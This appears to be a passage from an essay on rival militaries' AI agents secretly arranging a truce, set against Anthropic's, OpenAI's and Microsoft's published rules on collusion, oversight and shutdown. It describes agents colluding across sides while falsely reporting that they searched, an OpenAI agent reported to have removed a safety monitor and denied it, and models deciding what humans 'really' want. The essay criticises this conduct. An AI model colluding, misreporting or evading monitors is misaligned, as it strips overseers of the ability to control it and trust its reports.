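Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published rules that would count against a secret truce. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to collude with other AI systems, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour. It also suggests judging messages between agents by whether the humans in charge would approve if they fully understood them. Mutually acceptable restraint might pass that test, but the false reports that hide it would not.

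Anthropic does allow Claude to refuse all or part of a task openly. Claude need not give its reasons, but it should make clear that it is not helping. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes with approval a passage under which Claude should take "the stance of a transparent conscientious objector" and should not deliberately do worse work while pretending to try. The port agents break this rule when they claim to have searched.

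Anthropic also concedes the main argument for calling such coordination a success. A model that never acts against human oversight will not do so even when it would be right. The company accepts this drawback because nobody can yet verify an AI system's motives and reasoning well enough to allow exceptions.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that more capable models need judgment where their instructions run out, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The revision adds a principle about oversight that no instruction can override, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes in detail in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). The model must cooperate with authorised people who want to monitor, correct,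 replace or stop it. It may not falsify relevant information or evade monitoring, even indirectly. Because the model may be wrong even when it is confident, its judgment does not outrank a legitimate decision by those responsible. It should raise any objections through proper channels where they exist.

Another passage applies almost directly to two systems that decide their governments would really prefer peace. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences that a person has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually choose as a choice they have made. The new version of the spec also bars models from getting around a restriction by delegating the work, which would cover an agent that let a foreign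 counterpart do something the agent itself was not allowed to do. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the section on oversight. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about hard cases, and a secret truce that might be preventing a war would be a very hard case.

Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used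 the draft in training and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

The companies differ more over what a model should care about. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue for themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* reports that some acquaintances consider OpenAI's approach safer. They reason that a model with long-term goals can more easily conclude that it has to undermine oversight for the greater good than a model that only carries out the day's instructions and has no greater good to appeal to. The commenter is not fully persuaded, expecting OpenAI's models to get long-term goals too, through their instructions.

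That argument is right that giving military agents a strong commitment to peace carries a real risk. An agent that cares only about its orders has little reason to join a secret truce, unless its scoring rewards one. An agent that cares about peace always has a reason to join, and only its commitment to honesty would stop it. However, an agent that cares only about its orders would not object to a disastrous order.

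Publishing rules for a model does not guarantee that it will follow them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week before revising the Spec, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The rules also may not cover military systems. OpenAI wrote the Spec for the models in ChatGPT and those it offers to developers, and Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models do not fully fit its constitution.

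Even so, rules on one side could help a lot. If every American agent reliably reported its contacts with rival systems, Washington would learn about any truce, even if no Chinese developer had a similar rule.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give such power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

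Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is sensible but hard to apply to cyber agents. Removing one piece of hostile software is a task, much like a turn at a junction. Leaving all of a rival's software in place for three months is closer to foreign policy, yet an agent could end up doing this through thousands of small choices that each looked like part of its task.

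The dispute was also about power that people might choose to give away. Someone who thinks AI systems will eventually make better decisions about war than presidents can argue openly for giving them that power, and a legislature can vote on it. Two agents that arrange a truce in secret take that power without permission. If Washington wants its agents to make truces, it can authorise them to do so, set limits and require them to report each one.
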